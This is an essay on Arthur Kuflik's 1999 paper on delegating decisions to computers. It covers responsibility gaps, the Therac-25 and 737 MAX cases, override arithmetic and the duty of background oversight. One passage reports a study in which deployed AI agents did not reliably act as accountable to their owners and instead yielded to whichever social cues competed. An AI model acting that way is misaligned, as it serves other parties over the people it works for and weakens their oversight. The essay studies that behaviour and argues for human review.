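# Arthur Kuflik's "Computers in Control" (1999): when handing decisions to computers is rational and when it abdicates autonomy

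## Kuflik's question and the six meanings of "responsible"

In *Computers in Control* (1999), a paper on computer ethics, the philosopher Arthur Kuflik asks how much decision-making people may hand over to computers and what they must keep. He assumes that computers decide more reliably than people do, which is the assumption least favourable to human decision-makers.

Kuflik was teaching philosophy at the University of Vermont when he wrote the paper. According to Columbia University's *Arthur Kuflik, PhD*, he has been on the core faculty of its master's programme in bioethics since 2010. The paper appeared in the first volume of *Ethics and Information Technology*. Weckert (2007) reprinted it in the anthology *Computer Ethics*, beside two other papers on what computers should not do.

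Kuflik draws three conclusions. People should use the computer's memory, speed and stamina to make up for their own weaknesses, but computers can free them from error only to a limited extent, because fallible people design the machines. A morally autonomous person may defer to a better decision-maker, human or machine, as long as she stays ready to review that authority and take it back. Finally, some activities lose their point when someone or something else does them for us, because it can matter who does a thing as well as how it turns out.

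Kuflik considers two kinds of computer. Some run other machines, such as factories, trains, planes and weapons, and he calls these "meta-machines". Others are "expert systems", programs that take on problems human experts usually decide, such as managing the economy, diagnosing disease, prospecting for minerals and investigating crime. An expert system may start as an adviser, but its advice can become authoritative. As its expertise grows, people may come to rely on it as they rely on the human experts they put in charge of the Food and Drug Administration or the Federal Reserve. Or there may be nobody else to ask, so its output settles the matter by default.

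### The six senses

Kuflik distinguishes six senses of "responsible." He thinks it sounds natural to say that computers are becoming responsible for more and more decisions because the word is ambiguous.

*Causal responsibility* means being the proximate cause of something, as hurricane winds are responsible for felling an old oak. *Functional-role responsibility* means playing a regular part in a working system, as the heart is responsible for pumping blood and decomposer bacteria for recycling nitrogen in a forest. The wind plays no such part. Neither sense carries much moral weight, and computers plainly have both kinds of responsibility already.

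*Moral accountability* requires much more. People affected by an accountable agent's conduct may ask her to explain herself, and Kuflik admits that they might ask this of a computer too. But they may also expect her to give good reasons, weigh reasons she had not thought of, concede when those are stronger than her own, and, if she has neither a good reason nor a good excuse, apologise and look for ways to make amends. A heart could not take part in such an exchange. In the *honorific* sense, "responsible" is a term of praise for an accountable person who takes care over how her behaviour affects others. Its opposite is "irresponsible", which also applies only to accountable agents.

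*Role-responsibility* comes from the division of labour, which people need because nobody is self-sufficient. Whoever justifiably holds a task is responsible for it, whether or not she does it carefully. *Oversight responsibility* is a special case in which the task is to review how someone or something else performs and to back up, override or suspend that performance. Kuflik's example is power steering. When it fails, the driver can still turn the wheel by hand, though with more effort, and to that extent she has kept a more responsible role for herself. People who build a system with no way to intervene are still accountable for it, and Kuflik would even commend them if it were demonstrably more reliable than a comparable system with a human override.

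Kuflik uses these senses to state what he calls the Key Issue: if people must answer for a result, how much of the job can they hand to a computer, keeping no power to check its work and step in, and still act with proper care? He believes they can never give up oversight entirely. He allows that the computer's job may be a role-responsibility, but he also says that this sense seems to blend functional role with moral accountability, which today's computers lack. The sensible way to reconcile these statements is that the computer holds the role, while the people who gave it the role owe the justification.

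Suppose a town lets a computer dose the chlorine in its drinking water. One night a faulty sensor reads too low, the computer opens the valve too far, and several people fall ill. The computer is causally responsible, because its command opened the valve. It has functional-role responsibility every night, since keeping the chlorine within bounds is its part in the plant. The people who fell ill want an answer, but the computer can supply only a log of the reading and the rule it applied. If they object that the plant should have had a second sensor, the chief engineer has to weigh the objection and perhaps concede it, apologise and see that the town pays their medical bills. She is morally accountable. Whether she was also responsible in the honorific sense depends on how she behaved beforehand, such as whether she tested the sensors every month or skipped the tests to save money. The computer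 holds the dosing role justifiably if the town had good grounds for the choice, such as a better record than that of the staff who used to turn the valve. The night operator, who watches the readings and can close the valve by hand, has oversight responsibility. For this town, the Key Issue is whether the engineer could responsibly remove both the night operator and the hand valve if the computer's record was good enough.

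### Why people stay answerable

When a computer decides something, it also carries out human decisions about which factors count and which problem-solving strategy to use. Kuflik calls the human decisions fundamental and the computer's decisions implementational. On this view, a programmed computer is an instrument of human will like earlier technologies, though vastly more complex, and the people who designed and programmed it bear the ultimate moral responsibility for the results. Later in the paper, he gives another reason for holding humans responsible. They decide whether to rely on the computer at all, and they must answer for that decision.

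The two grounds are separate, though easy to confuse. An argument could undermine the claim about where the computer's decisions came from without affecting the claim about the choice to use it.

Neither ground settles which people must answer. Kuflik notes that when many people build a system, each finds it harder to recognise his or her own share of responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) gives the example of two 737 MAX airliners that crashed in 2018 and 2019. Investigators pointed to design errors, human errors, organisational culture and lack of training. Many people could have acted differently, and the difficulty of identifying which of them must answer does not mean that nobody must. Authority by default is more awkward for Kuflik, because nobody ever decided to rely on the program. He would have to say that people decide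 to rely on it by continuing to follow it.

### Programs that learn

In the paper's fourth note, Kuflik reports an objection from James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College who had written on computer decisions in 1979. Moor objected that programmed computers can evolve beyond their original programs, so people's original decisions may have little bearing on what the machine does now. Kuflik replies that people made the machine capable of evolving, or programmed the computer that programmed it, and that "in some sense" they must still bear the ultimate responsibility.

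Causal responsibility passes easily down such a chain, but Kuflik needs moral accountability, which a causal chain does not establish. Nobody holds a steel mill morally accountable for a stabbing, for example. *Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies*, a later paper in the same journal, tries to get from one to the other by tracing a system's rules back to whoever or whatever supplied them, then tracing that supplier's rules back in turn. If every such line ends after finitely many steps in a human being outside the system, then the system is not a moral agent and those human beings are responsible. Learning programs fail this test because the part that changes the rules stays as a programmer wrote it. The number of steps makes no difference, since a mousetrap is the same mousetrap however many generations of machines came before it. The paper also holds that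 someone who switches on a machine without knowing what it will build is responsible for whatever it builds, because she chose to use it. The argument depends mostly on this last claim, which bases responsibility on the machine's use rather than its origin.

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), published in the same journal as Kuflik's paper, came to the opposite conclusion. Matthias argues that responsibility requires control, so people can justly hold someone responsible only if she knew the relevant facts and could choose among alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the maker is responsible for flaws, and the operator is responsible for what happens when the machine works as the manual describes. This division fails for a machine that learns in use, because it changes its own rules after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines an office lift that adapts to the traffic and one day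 leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, so that she misses a meeting at considerable cost. The maker can truthfully say that the lift's behaviour came from what it had learned in the building and that nobody could have predicted it. The error isn't a defect in the usual sense either, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or face a "responsibility gap", a class of machine actions for which nobody had enough control to take responsibility.

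Matthias is right about the particular act, since the maker did not choose to strand anybody. But it does not follow that nobody has to answer for it. An accountable person in Kuflik's sense may have a good excuse, and saying "we could not have predicted this" is one way of answering. Matthias comes close to granting this in a footnote, where he writes that the maker might still be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warning, but he calls that "a different point". For Kuflik it is the main point. A maker who cannot predict any single error may also know perfectly well that there will be errors. Matthias replies that a statistical fact is no guarantee and so does not help with the question of responsibility. This seems wrong, because a drug company is accountable for the rate of a side effect even though it cannot say which patients will suffer it.

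Matthias's examples are a stronger objection to checking a machine case by case. One is a program that detects lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. He observes that requiring an expert to confirm each diagnosis would be no use, since the program is there because no expert is. This is a nearly pure case of authority by default. People can still review the program's record from time to time.

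Large language models, which acquire their abilities by training on text, have shifted the dispute. Kuflik wrote about people who write problem-solving strategies into a program. The makers of a language model instead choose the data, the objective and the training method, and the model develops its strategies during training. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) adds that engineers can describe a model's general tendencies but cannot easily say why it produced a particular word, and that no single party controls a given output, so each can point to the system's complexity to play down its own share of responsibility. The claim about origins is much weaker than it was in 1999. But many released models no longer change their internal settings in use, so their makers can test the same model that the public will get, which the maker of Matthias's lift could not do.

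The responsibility gap reopens with AI agents, systems that pursue open-ended goals over many steps with little supervision. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies Matthias's argument to them, arguing that an agent may commit a crime for which no one is responsible, because the law cannot hold the agent responsible and the developer could not predict what it would do. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of agents in deployment, finds responsibility neither clearly attributable nor enforceable under current designs, and asks whether it should fall on the owner, the user who triggered the behaviour or the organisation that deployed the agent. Each of these candidates chose to own, instruct or deploy the agent, so the choice to use it is still a ground for holding them responsible, but there is no rule for dividing the responsibility among them.

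California has written part of such a rule. Its bill AB 316 stops defendants from pleading that an AI autonomously caused the harm, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025). The law firm Baker Botts gives the law's effective date as 1 January 2026 and notes that it covers those who developed, modified or used the system. AGORA's *California AB 316*, an entry in a database of AI laws, adds that defendants may still bring evidence about causation and foreseeability. Californian civil courts therefore follow Kuflik's view in not accepting the AI's autonomy as a defence, but evidence that the harm was unforeseeable may still help a defendant, which leaves some room for Matthias's view.

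### When a gap might be welcome

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, accepts that machines can create responsibility gaps and argues that people should welcome some of them. A tragic choice is one in which moral obligations conflict and cannot all be met. A doctor who can save only one of two patients, one aged 80 and the other 50, will leave an obligation unmet and feel regret whichever she chooses. People sometimes pass such choices to others, but this may only move the distress to them, as it does with the content moderators who look at traumatising posts so that Facebook's users need not. Machines feel no distress, so handing them the choice causes less of it, provided nobody then traces the responsibility back to a person. Danaher limits the argument to tragic choices and to systems that people have reason to consider reliable, and he warns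 that too much delegation could weaken people's own ability to make moral decisions.

An obvious reply is that somebody still chose to delegate. The philosopher Di Nucci gives the example of hospital managers who let a machine allocate their budget. They would have been responsible for the allocation if they had made it themselves, so he asks why they aren't responsible when the machine makes it. Danaher answers that delegating and deciding are separate acts. Two farmers who take a dispute over a field to an arbitrator may be blameless for doing so, whatever the arbitrator rules. He adds that when a choice is truly tragic, nobody ought to have borne responsibility for the outcome in the first place.

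Kuflik could accept much of this. People can be answerable for a decision without being at fault, and managers who can show that the choice was tragic and the system sound have given the kind of account he asks for. Danaher also wants open deliberation before the decision to delegate. They disagree mainly over opacity. Danaher suggests that designers may sometimes do well to leave unclear how a system weighs competing values, since an explicit formula would bring back the burden of the choice. But people who cannot see how a system makes its trade-offs will struggle to tell whether it still makes them acceptably, and a reviewer could judge it by little except the outcomes.

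### Whether a machine could answer for itself

The discussion so far has treated the computer as something that cannot answer for its actions. Kuflik does not take this to be true by definition. He leaves aside whether computers think or are conscious, partly because the question is too large for a short paper, but mainly because he thinks people can work out a responsible policy on relying on computers without settling it. His note 38 gives a better reason. He says the considerations against giving a computer irrevocable authority are the same as those against giving it to a fellow human, and nobody doubts that humans are conscious.

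Kuflik writes that judging in advance that only flesh-and-blood, carbon-based beings could ever be accountable would be "something akin to racism". Accountability should depend on how an agent functions, and the material of its body does not settle whether it can give and weigh reasons. In note 38 he allows that computers could evolve into moral agents but adds that they are not there yet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy wrongly lists him among critics who deny that computers can have the capacities moral agency requires.

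Kuflik's test is harder to apply to today's language models because they fluently produce reasons, concessions and apologies. But the test concerns how an agent actually functions, and the evidence in *Agents of Chaos* is discouraging. The agents did not reliably behave as though they were accountable to their owners, and instead tried to satisfy whatever social cues were competing at the time. An agent that yields to one person's cue and then to the next person's is not weighing reasons in the way Kuflik describes. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) proposes finding ways for third parties and the state to hold either an AI itself or an entity tied to it, such as its owner, accountable. Such a legal device could be useful whether or not the AI passed Kuflik's test.

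If a machine could weigh reasons and make amends, Kuflik's reply to Moor would need a limit that he never supplies. Kuflik says that the people who programmed a self-reprogramming computer are ultimately responsible for what follows, however many programs stand in between. Without a limit, the makers of such a machine would be answerable for everything it ever did, as if parents had to answer for the conduct of their grown children.

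## Reliability, and when people should be able to interrupt a computer

Kuflik assumes that computers are more reliable than people, but he gives reasons to doubt that anyone could show this for safety-critical tasks, where an error can injure or kill. He takes these reasons from software engineers and others who wrote about computing between 1987 and 1995.

Tests of a program's reliability cover only a small part of what it can do, because each branch in the code multiplies the number of paths through it. Kuflik quotes Martyn Thomas, whose company wrote high-reliability software for Britain's air force, on a 100-line module with 38 million possible paths. Valid input could send the program down 500,000 of them.

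Running a program for a long time does not solve the problem either. Littlewood and Strigini, two reliability researchers whom Kuflik quotes, wrote in 1992 that testing can establish modest reliability, in the range of one failure every few years. Critical applications often require far more. If a requirement allowed one failure in a billion hours, a single machine would take about 114,000 years to run that long. When a test reveals a fault, the repair may introduce a new one, which could leave the program less reliable than before.

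Small errors in software can also have very large effects. A beam that is a millimetre short makes a bridge slightly weaker, so engineers can set a tolerance, test at a few points and assume that the structure behaves similarly in between. They cannot make that assumption about software. One wrong character in a control program sent an Atlas rocket off course, and controllers had to destroy it along with its payload, Mariner I, the first American interplanetary spacecraft.

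Engineers often make hardware safer by duplicating it, and some have tried this with software. Several teams write the same program separately, and the system adopts the output that most versions agree on. If two versions each failed once in 1,000 runs, independently of each other, they would fail together only once in a million. But experiments found that separate teams often make the same mistakes, so joint failures are more common than they would be if the failures were independent. The extra complexity can also cause failures. The first space shuttle had four computers running the same software and a fifth running a different system, and a bug that arose from this arrangement delayed the launch at the last minute.

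A program can also do exactly what its designers specified and still be dangerous. On 5 October 1960 the American missile-warning system reported a massive Soviet attack with 99.9 per cent certainty because a radar in Greenland had picked up the rising moon. Nobody had thought of the moon when specifying the system, so a mathematical proof that the code matched its specification would not have helped.

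All this evidence concerns programs that people wrote line by line. Counting paths through the code is little help in judging a system that learns from data, so engineers measure how often it errs on large sets of test cases. This can give a good estimate of common errors, but very rare ones are still hard to measure, and the test cases may leave out something unforeseen, like the moon.

Kuflik argues that, for the time being, people should limit computer control mainly to work that is not safety-critical, such as running a fully robotic factory. Where safety is at stake but continuous human control would be even less reliable, he says people may still need a way to override the computer or back it up.

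Even a computer that only advises can be dangerous. Kuflik cites the engineer Henry Petroski on computer-aided design. When engineers calculated stresses by hand, the labour limited how much they could analyse, and they generally made structures stronger than necessary. A program can trim every part to its minimum weight. If the engineer has made a mistake in the model, the structure then has little spare strength to absorb it, and someone with no feel for the structure is unlikely to notice a suspicious number.

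### The Therac-25 accidents

Kuflik's main example of a failed system is the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993) describes six massive overdoses that occurred between June 1985 and January 1987. Three of the patients died from the overdoses.

The machine treated shallow tumours with an electron beam and deeper ones with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam about 100 times as strong at a target. A turntable moved the right equipment for each treatment into the beam's path. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient could receive a huge dose. The previous model, the Therac-20, had independent hardware that prevented this, but for the Therac-25 AECL relied largely on software. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming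 errors and put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying the number.

Leveson and Turner describe two programming errors in detail. The first caused both accidents at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas. The operator typed "x" for X-ray where she meant "e" for electron, then moved the cursor up and corrected it. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets. If she made the correction within that time, one part of the program moved the turntable to the electron position while another kept the beam settings for X-rays. She triggered the error because she was experienced and typed fast.

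The second error caused an accident in Yakima, Washington. A counter in the program went up by one on each pass through a set-up routine, and the program checked the turntable only if the counter was not zero. The counter could not hold a number above 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass and the program skipped the check. If the operator pressed "set" at that moment, the beam could come on while the turntable was in a position meant only for aiming with a light.

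Kuflik's account appears to merge at least two patients. He describes a 66-year-old Texan who received a fatal overdose, and a technician who responded to "the agonized cries" by denying that the man could have been burned. The denial comes from an essay by Helen Nissenbaum, also in Weckert's anthology, who does not name the patient. Rose (1994), in *Fatal Dose*, identifies the 66-year-old as a bus driver, the second of the two Tyler victims. According to Leveson and Turner, his operator heard him moaning, rushed in, asked what he felt and went straight to the hospital physicist. The denial better fits the case of a 61-year-old woman in Marietta, Georgia, ten months earlier, who told the technician "You burned me" and was told that this was not possible.

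The mix-up matters because Kuflik concludes that staff should have been ready to respond to the patient and shut the machine down. The operator in the bus driver's case did respond, but the machine had already shut itself down. The driver died three weeks later. In simulations of the Tyler fault, the beam stayed on for about 0.3 seconds, too briefly for anyone to intervene.

The table lists what an attentive operator could have done in each accident and what warnings already existed. The dates and events come from Leveson and Turner and from Huff, in *Therac-25 Timeline*.

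| Accident | What an attentive operator could have done | Earlier warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Marietta, June 1985 | Probably nothing | None known |
| Hamilton, Ontario, July 1985 | Gone to the patient after the first shutdown instead of restarting four times | The Marietta physicist had asked AECL about a possible overdose |
| Yakima, December 1985 | Probably nothing, as the burn appeared later | AECL knew of the Hamilton injury, and a Canadian regulator had asked for hardware interlocks |
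| Tyler, March 1986 | Prevented a second burst, with a working camera or intercom | Yakima had reported a possible overdose |
| Tyler, April 1986 | Nothing more than she did | The first Tyler patient had suffered a burn three weeks earlier, after the same error message |
| Yakima, January 1987 | Prevented a second burst and perhaps halved the dose | The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had declared the machine defective |

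An alert operator might therefore have reduced the harm in three of the accidents but could not have prevented any of them. Even in those three, the operators had little information. At Tyler in March 1986, the console showed "Malfunction 54" and a dose of 6 units where the operator had requested 202. An AECL technician later testified that the message meant the dose was either too high or too low. The camera was unplugged and the intercom was broken, so she could not see or hear the patient. She pressed the key to proceed, as she usually did when the machine paused. The patient was getting up to look for help when the second burst hit him.

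Withdrawing the machines after the Hamilton accident would have spared the four later patients. AECL instead blamed a faulty switch, although it could not reproduce the fault, and told hospitals that its modifications had made the machine safer by "at least five orders of magnitude". When Yakima reported its first injury, AECL replied that there had apparently been no similar ones. AECL had not given the hospitals the evidence they needed to judge the risk. The FDA did not recommend ending routine use until February 1987, after the sixth accident.

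Stopping the machines also meant telling patients they could not have their treatment, as Gordon Symonds, a physicist with the Canadian regulator, told Rose. The Tyler machine had treated more than 500 patients before its first known accident. These facts make the delay in withdrawing the machines easier to understand, but they don't excuse AECL for telling hospitals that overdoses were impossible.

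Hardware interlocks were already available as a remedy. Leveson and Turner point out that the Therac-20 contained the same error that caused the Tyler deaths, but its interlocks limited the consequences. At a school in Chicago, where students made all kinds of typing mistakes, the error only blew fuses. In a note, Kuflik says he thinks such physical barriers could prevent a single catastrophic dose but not a series of moderate overdoses, and he sees no comparable barrier that could keep a jet on automatic pilot from hitting a mountain.

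### The passenger jet

Kuflik argues that pilots should be able to override a computer even if it flies passenger jets more reliably than they do. He is answering an imagined objector who says that such a computer should do the job entirely, with no way for people to intervene. Kuflik distinguishes between subtle and gross departures from good performance. A pilot who is bored, or who thinks he could save 5 per cent of the fuel, should leave a normal flight alone. But suppose the plane suddenly dives towards a crowded area, or approaches Los Angeles too low to clear the San Gabriel Mountains and heads straight for Mount Baldy. The crew may be able to see the danger coming, and it would be absurd for them to sit still because the computer has the better record.

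The objector misreads the average reliability figure, which combines many ordinary flights with a few emergencies. A computer can have a better average than a crew because it does better on ordinary flights, and still do worse in some rare emergency. If people can reliably recognise that emergency when it happens, they can take over then and leave the computer in charge the rest of the time.

Kuflik uses the term "situational override" for any power to interrupt the computer while it is working. An unlimited override lets the crew step in whenever they think they know better, so it would allow the pilot with the fuel-saving idea to intervene. A special-contingency override, the kind Kuflik's argument supports, covers only well-defined emergencies in which the computer's error is obvious.

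But a very reliable computer gives people a reason to doubt the pilot. Someone suggested to Kuflik that a pilot who sees the plane heading for a mountain is more likely to be hallucinating. Kuflik accepts that this could sometimes be true, and suggests that the override could require two or more authorised crew members to agree and enter their personal codes. In his example, the pilot also asks the co-pilot, the flight attendants and any passengers who have flown planes, and they all see the mountain too. A fault in the program is then far more likely than a shared hallucination. If the objector replies that the pilot may be hallucinating the witnesses as well, Kuflik answers that someone who doubts that much should also doubt the computer's excellent record.

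The choice depends on how often each side errs and what the errors cost. An override reduces the number of crashes if:

The chance that the computer fails grossly and the crew then saves the aircraft is greater than the chance that the crew overrides a sound computer and causes a crash.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the computer fails grossly once in a million flights and the crew then has a 0.5 chance of saving the aircraft by overriding it. The override then prevents 0.5 crashes per million flights. Suppose crews also override a sound computer ten times in a million flights, with a 0.1 chance of a crash each time. These mistakes cause 1 crash per million flights, so the override does more harm than good. If a two-person rule cut the mistaken overrides to one in a million flights, they would cause only 0.1 crashes per million, and the override would be worth having.

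If the crew tries the override in every real failure, about ten in eleven overrides by a single pilot are mistaken, so the objector is right to be suspicious. Under the two-person rule, half are still mistaken. The override is still worth having because using it needlessly seldom causes a crash. Entering a second code takes time, which may reduce the chance of rescue, but that chance could fall from 0.5 to just over 0.1 before the override did more harm than good.

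The result also depends on how reliable the computer is. If engineers made it ten times as reliable and nothing else changed, the override would prevent 0.05 crashes per million flights and cause 0.1, so removing it would save lives. Kuflik can accept this because he allows that giving up a situational override may be advisable in rare cases, as long as people can still review the arrangement and end it.

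### Two real aircraft

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, resemble the nosedive in Kuflik's example. A program called MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor showed the wing at too steep an angle to the air. On both flights the sensor reading was wrong, and the program repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

The pilots could override MCAS with two switches that cut power to the motor adjusting the tail. The day before the first crash, another Lion Air crew met the same fault on the same aircraft, used the switches and landed safely. The crew on the next flight did not use them. In the second crash, the Ethiopian Airlines crew used the switches, but the plane was flying too fast for them to adjust the tail by hand. After the power came back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

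These flights support Kuflik's claim that a crew can save an aircraft when its computer is grossly wrong. They also show that a failure can be obvious even when its cause and remedy are not. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals before the first crash, and American investigators later criticised the company's assumptions about how pilots would react to several alarms at once. A crew that has to work out which system is failing may have much less than a 0.5 chance of saving the aircraft.

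MCAS was itself a kind of override, since it acted against the pilots' commands, and it relied on one sensor to do so. Boeing later changed it to compare two sensors and stay inactive if they disagreed strongly. This is much like Kuflik's two-person code, with sensors in place of crew members.

The F-16 fighter has an automatic ground-collision avoidance system, which the US Air Force began fitting in 2014. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot has not reacted, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. In 2016 it saved a student pilot in Arizona who had lost consciousness during a hard turn.

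Kuflik's inference applies here with the roles reversed. A pilot may fly a fighter better than the computer overall and still do worse in an identifiable emergency, such as when he is unconscious. The inequality also applies, with a failing pilot in place of the failing computer. The designers kept needless interventions rare by making the system wait until almost the last moment, and they let the pilot override it. The system is close to the barrier against mountains that Kuflik thought a jet could not have, although it depends on software and an accurate map, which can also fail.

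### Whether people will be paying attention

An override is useful only if someone notices the emergency in time. Kuflik concedes in a note that people who have nothing to do except intervene in rare catastrophes may become too inattentive to respond quickly and skilfully. He proposes giving them meaningful work while the computer is in control, such as asking it questions and collecting data on the state of the machine. He also cites Leveson's book *Safeware*, which advises giving operators adequate feedback, letting them keep some manual involvement and having them practise solving problems.

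The Therac-25 accidents suggest that keeping people busy is not enough to keep them alert. The Tyler operator was entering prescriptions, correcting them and restarting the machine. Leveson and Turner report that one operator involved in an overdose had become insensitive to the machine's constant malfunctions. Her instructors had told her of "so many safety mechanisms" that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible. At another clinic, a therapist reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. Operators in this position learn that most warnings don't signal danger. They needed fewer false alarms and a display that distinguished a harmless pause from a dangerous dose.

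Inattention also changes the calculation for the jet. As failures become rarer, crews have less reason to expect one and fewer chances to practise handling it. If the chance of rescue fell from 0.5 to 0.05, the override would prevent 0.05 crashes per million flights, while mistaken overrides would cause 0.1 per million even with the two-person rule. The override would then cause more crashes than it prevented, so the case for having one depends partly on the active roles and regular practice that Kuflik proposes for crews.

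*Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem*, a paper in *Minds and Machines*, argues that because operators can become complacent or over-reliant, people should not, except in special circumstances, use algorithmic tools for high-stakes or safety-critical decisions unless the tools are significantly better than humans at the task. Kuflik's second rule is more permissive. It lets people use a flawed computer, with an override as protection, where continuous human control would be even less reliable. That is reasonable if the supervisors can catch the computer's errors, which someone would have to test with the actual crew and controls.

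## Why the delegation itself must stay open to review

Kuflik thinks people may, in rare cases, give up the power to interrupt a computer, but never the power to reconsider whether to use it at all. He calls the duty to keep reconsidering "background oversight responsibility" and derives it from an account of what it takes to stay in charge of one's own moral life.

### Deferring without abdicating

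According to Kuflik, responsible people keep "higher-order control" over the moral quality of their lives and surroundings. He calls this autonomous moral functioning. An autonomous person doesn't have to deliberate constantly, since she is still monitoring herself rationally when she sees good reason to stop collecting information and act. She can also rely on others, who may be better placed to gather the morally relevant facts, or even to consider them with the right sympathy and detachment. But she is prepared to justify whatever she does, including relying on others.

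An autonomous person can stay in control without constantly deliberating. She remains passively alert to prominent signs that something is wrong, and from time to time she fully reviews her life and principles. In the town whose computer doses the drinking water, the engineer would show this passive alertness if she checked the plant after a cluster of stomach complaints. Her full review might be a yearly comparison of the computer's dosing record with laboratory samples.

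Kuflik compares relying on a computer to relying on a doctor. A patient reasonably defers to a well-recommended doctor about diagnosis and treatment. If the doctor is drunk, rambles about the distant past or prescribes sex with himself, the patient stops deferring. She would have abdicated her autonomy if she had resolved beforehand to do whatever he ordered. Kuflik finds this mistake in Plato's *Republic*, which he reads as holding that people owe unconditional obedience to the greatest available expert.

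The drunken doctor is an easy case because anyone paying attention would notice he was drunk. A surgeon whose patients get infections at twice the usual rate may seem perfectly competent to each patient, because detecting the problem requires comparing hundreds of records, which no patient can do.

### The argument for background oversight

Kuflik takes both the idea of higher-order control and the argument built on it from his own essay "The Inalienability of Autonomy", which *Philosophy & Public Affairs* published in 1984. There he argued against abdicating to other people, and in 1999 he applied the same reasoning to computers. It has four premises and a conclusion:

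1. People who rightly hand a task to a computer were competent to judge it and entitled to give it the task.
2. Unless their faculties have since declined, they are still competent and entitled.
3. Anything that fallible people build can fail.
4. Responsible people must be able to justify their continued reliance on it.
5. So they cannot reasonably give up the power to review the arrangement and end it, even where they can reasonably give up situational override.

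A pilot who overrides a computer sets her judgement against its judgement in a single case, often within seconds, and she may be the less reliable of the two. Someone reviewing the delegation can take months and examine thousands of cases, and she need not be able to do the computer's job. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) uses Sheridan's theory of how people supervise automated systems to make the related point that, as automation grows, the supervisor's work moves to the stages before and after the automated run, because close monitoring would defeat the purpose of automating.

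### Choosing a system and being able to judge it

People often choose a computer without being able to judge it. A hospital manager may buy a diagnostic program because it did well in published trials or because a colleague recommended it. That may be a sensible choice, but a year later she may not know how to tell whether the program is working well. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists four things an effective overseer needs: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. The manager has causal power because she can cancel the contract, but she lacks epistemic access because she cannot tell when she should.

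How much this matters depends on the kind of decision. Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, distinguishes decisions with clear standards from those with fuzzy ones. A horse either wins or does not, so anyone who can count can review a record of bets. Nobody can count a professor's correct grades in this way, so a reviewer has to examine the professor's reasons. Moor's example of a program that decides under fuzzy standards is MYCIN, which recommended drugs for bacterial infections and could explain its advice. Experts accepted its recommendations in 75 per cent of cases, but they disagreed with one another about some treatments. The manager could check whether a program predicts next week's admissions correctly, but she would need doctors to review a program like MYCIN.

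Competence and entitlement can also belong to different people. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, traces responsibility back to the people who decided to delegate, even after they have lost control of the system. These include the people who hand over the task on the spot and those who designed and approved the system. In one of her examples, shadows across a road make a self-driving car slow to detect a child, and the passenger has too few seconds to take over. The passenger can stop using the car but probably cannot assess its sensors. The people who approved the car can assess the sensors, but only if reports of such accidents reach them. Kuflik's first premise therefore fits an organisation with good reporting better than it fits most individuals.

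Delegators who lack the competence to review decisions can have someone else do it. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes an operator who let AI agents write software and do much of the technical review, but who kept control of what entered production. Adding another reviewer shifted part of the problem rather than solving it, because the operator then had to judge what evidence the reviewer had and how much authority to give it.

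The same difficulty arises when one organisation reviews another. Suppose a company reports that its AI models are very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and an outside group checks the report. The group might agree, but mainly because the models are not yet capable of doing much harm. If the company let the group read confidential records, the group might find gaps in the company's monitoring that the public could not have seen.

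Such a review could not show that the models were safe if the company's tests were too weak to reveal a higher risk. If the review was reassuring because the models' capabilities were limited, someone would have to repeat it as the models improved. If the group could only publish its judgement, the company or a government would still have to withdraw the models.

### Whether reliance wears away the skill

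Kuflik's second premise makes an exception for people whose faculties have declined so far that they are no longer responsible agents, as might happen with dementia. But people can keep their general faculties and still lose one skill because a computer now exercises it for them. Kuflik himself warns that if people rely on computers so heavily that they lose touch with the human experience behind the programs, their fallibility "is magnified rather than mitigated".

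Petroski's engineers, who have no feel for the structures their software analyses, fit this description. Petroski adds that dependence on computers has led engineers to attempt problems that colleagues with a more realistic sense of their limits avoided. The loss can also happen between generations. An engineer who spent years calculating stresses by hand may notice when a program's answer looks wrong, but a successor who inherited the program may never have learned to recognize such errors.

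Some direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced an AI system for detecting polyps. From then on, the date of each examination determined whether the system was used. They compared only examinations done without AI, setting those from about the three months before the system was introduced against those from the three months after.

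The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before the AI was introduced and in 22.4 per cent of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 per cent lower.

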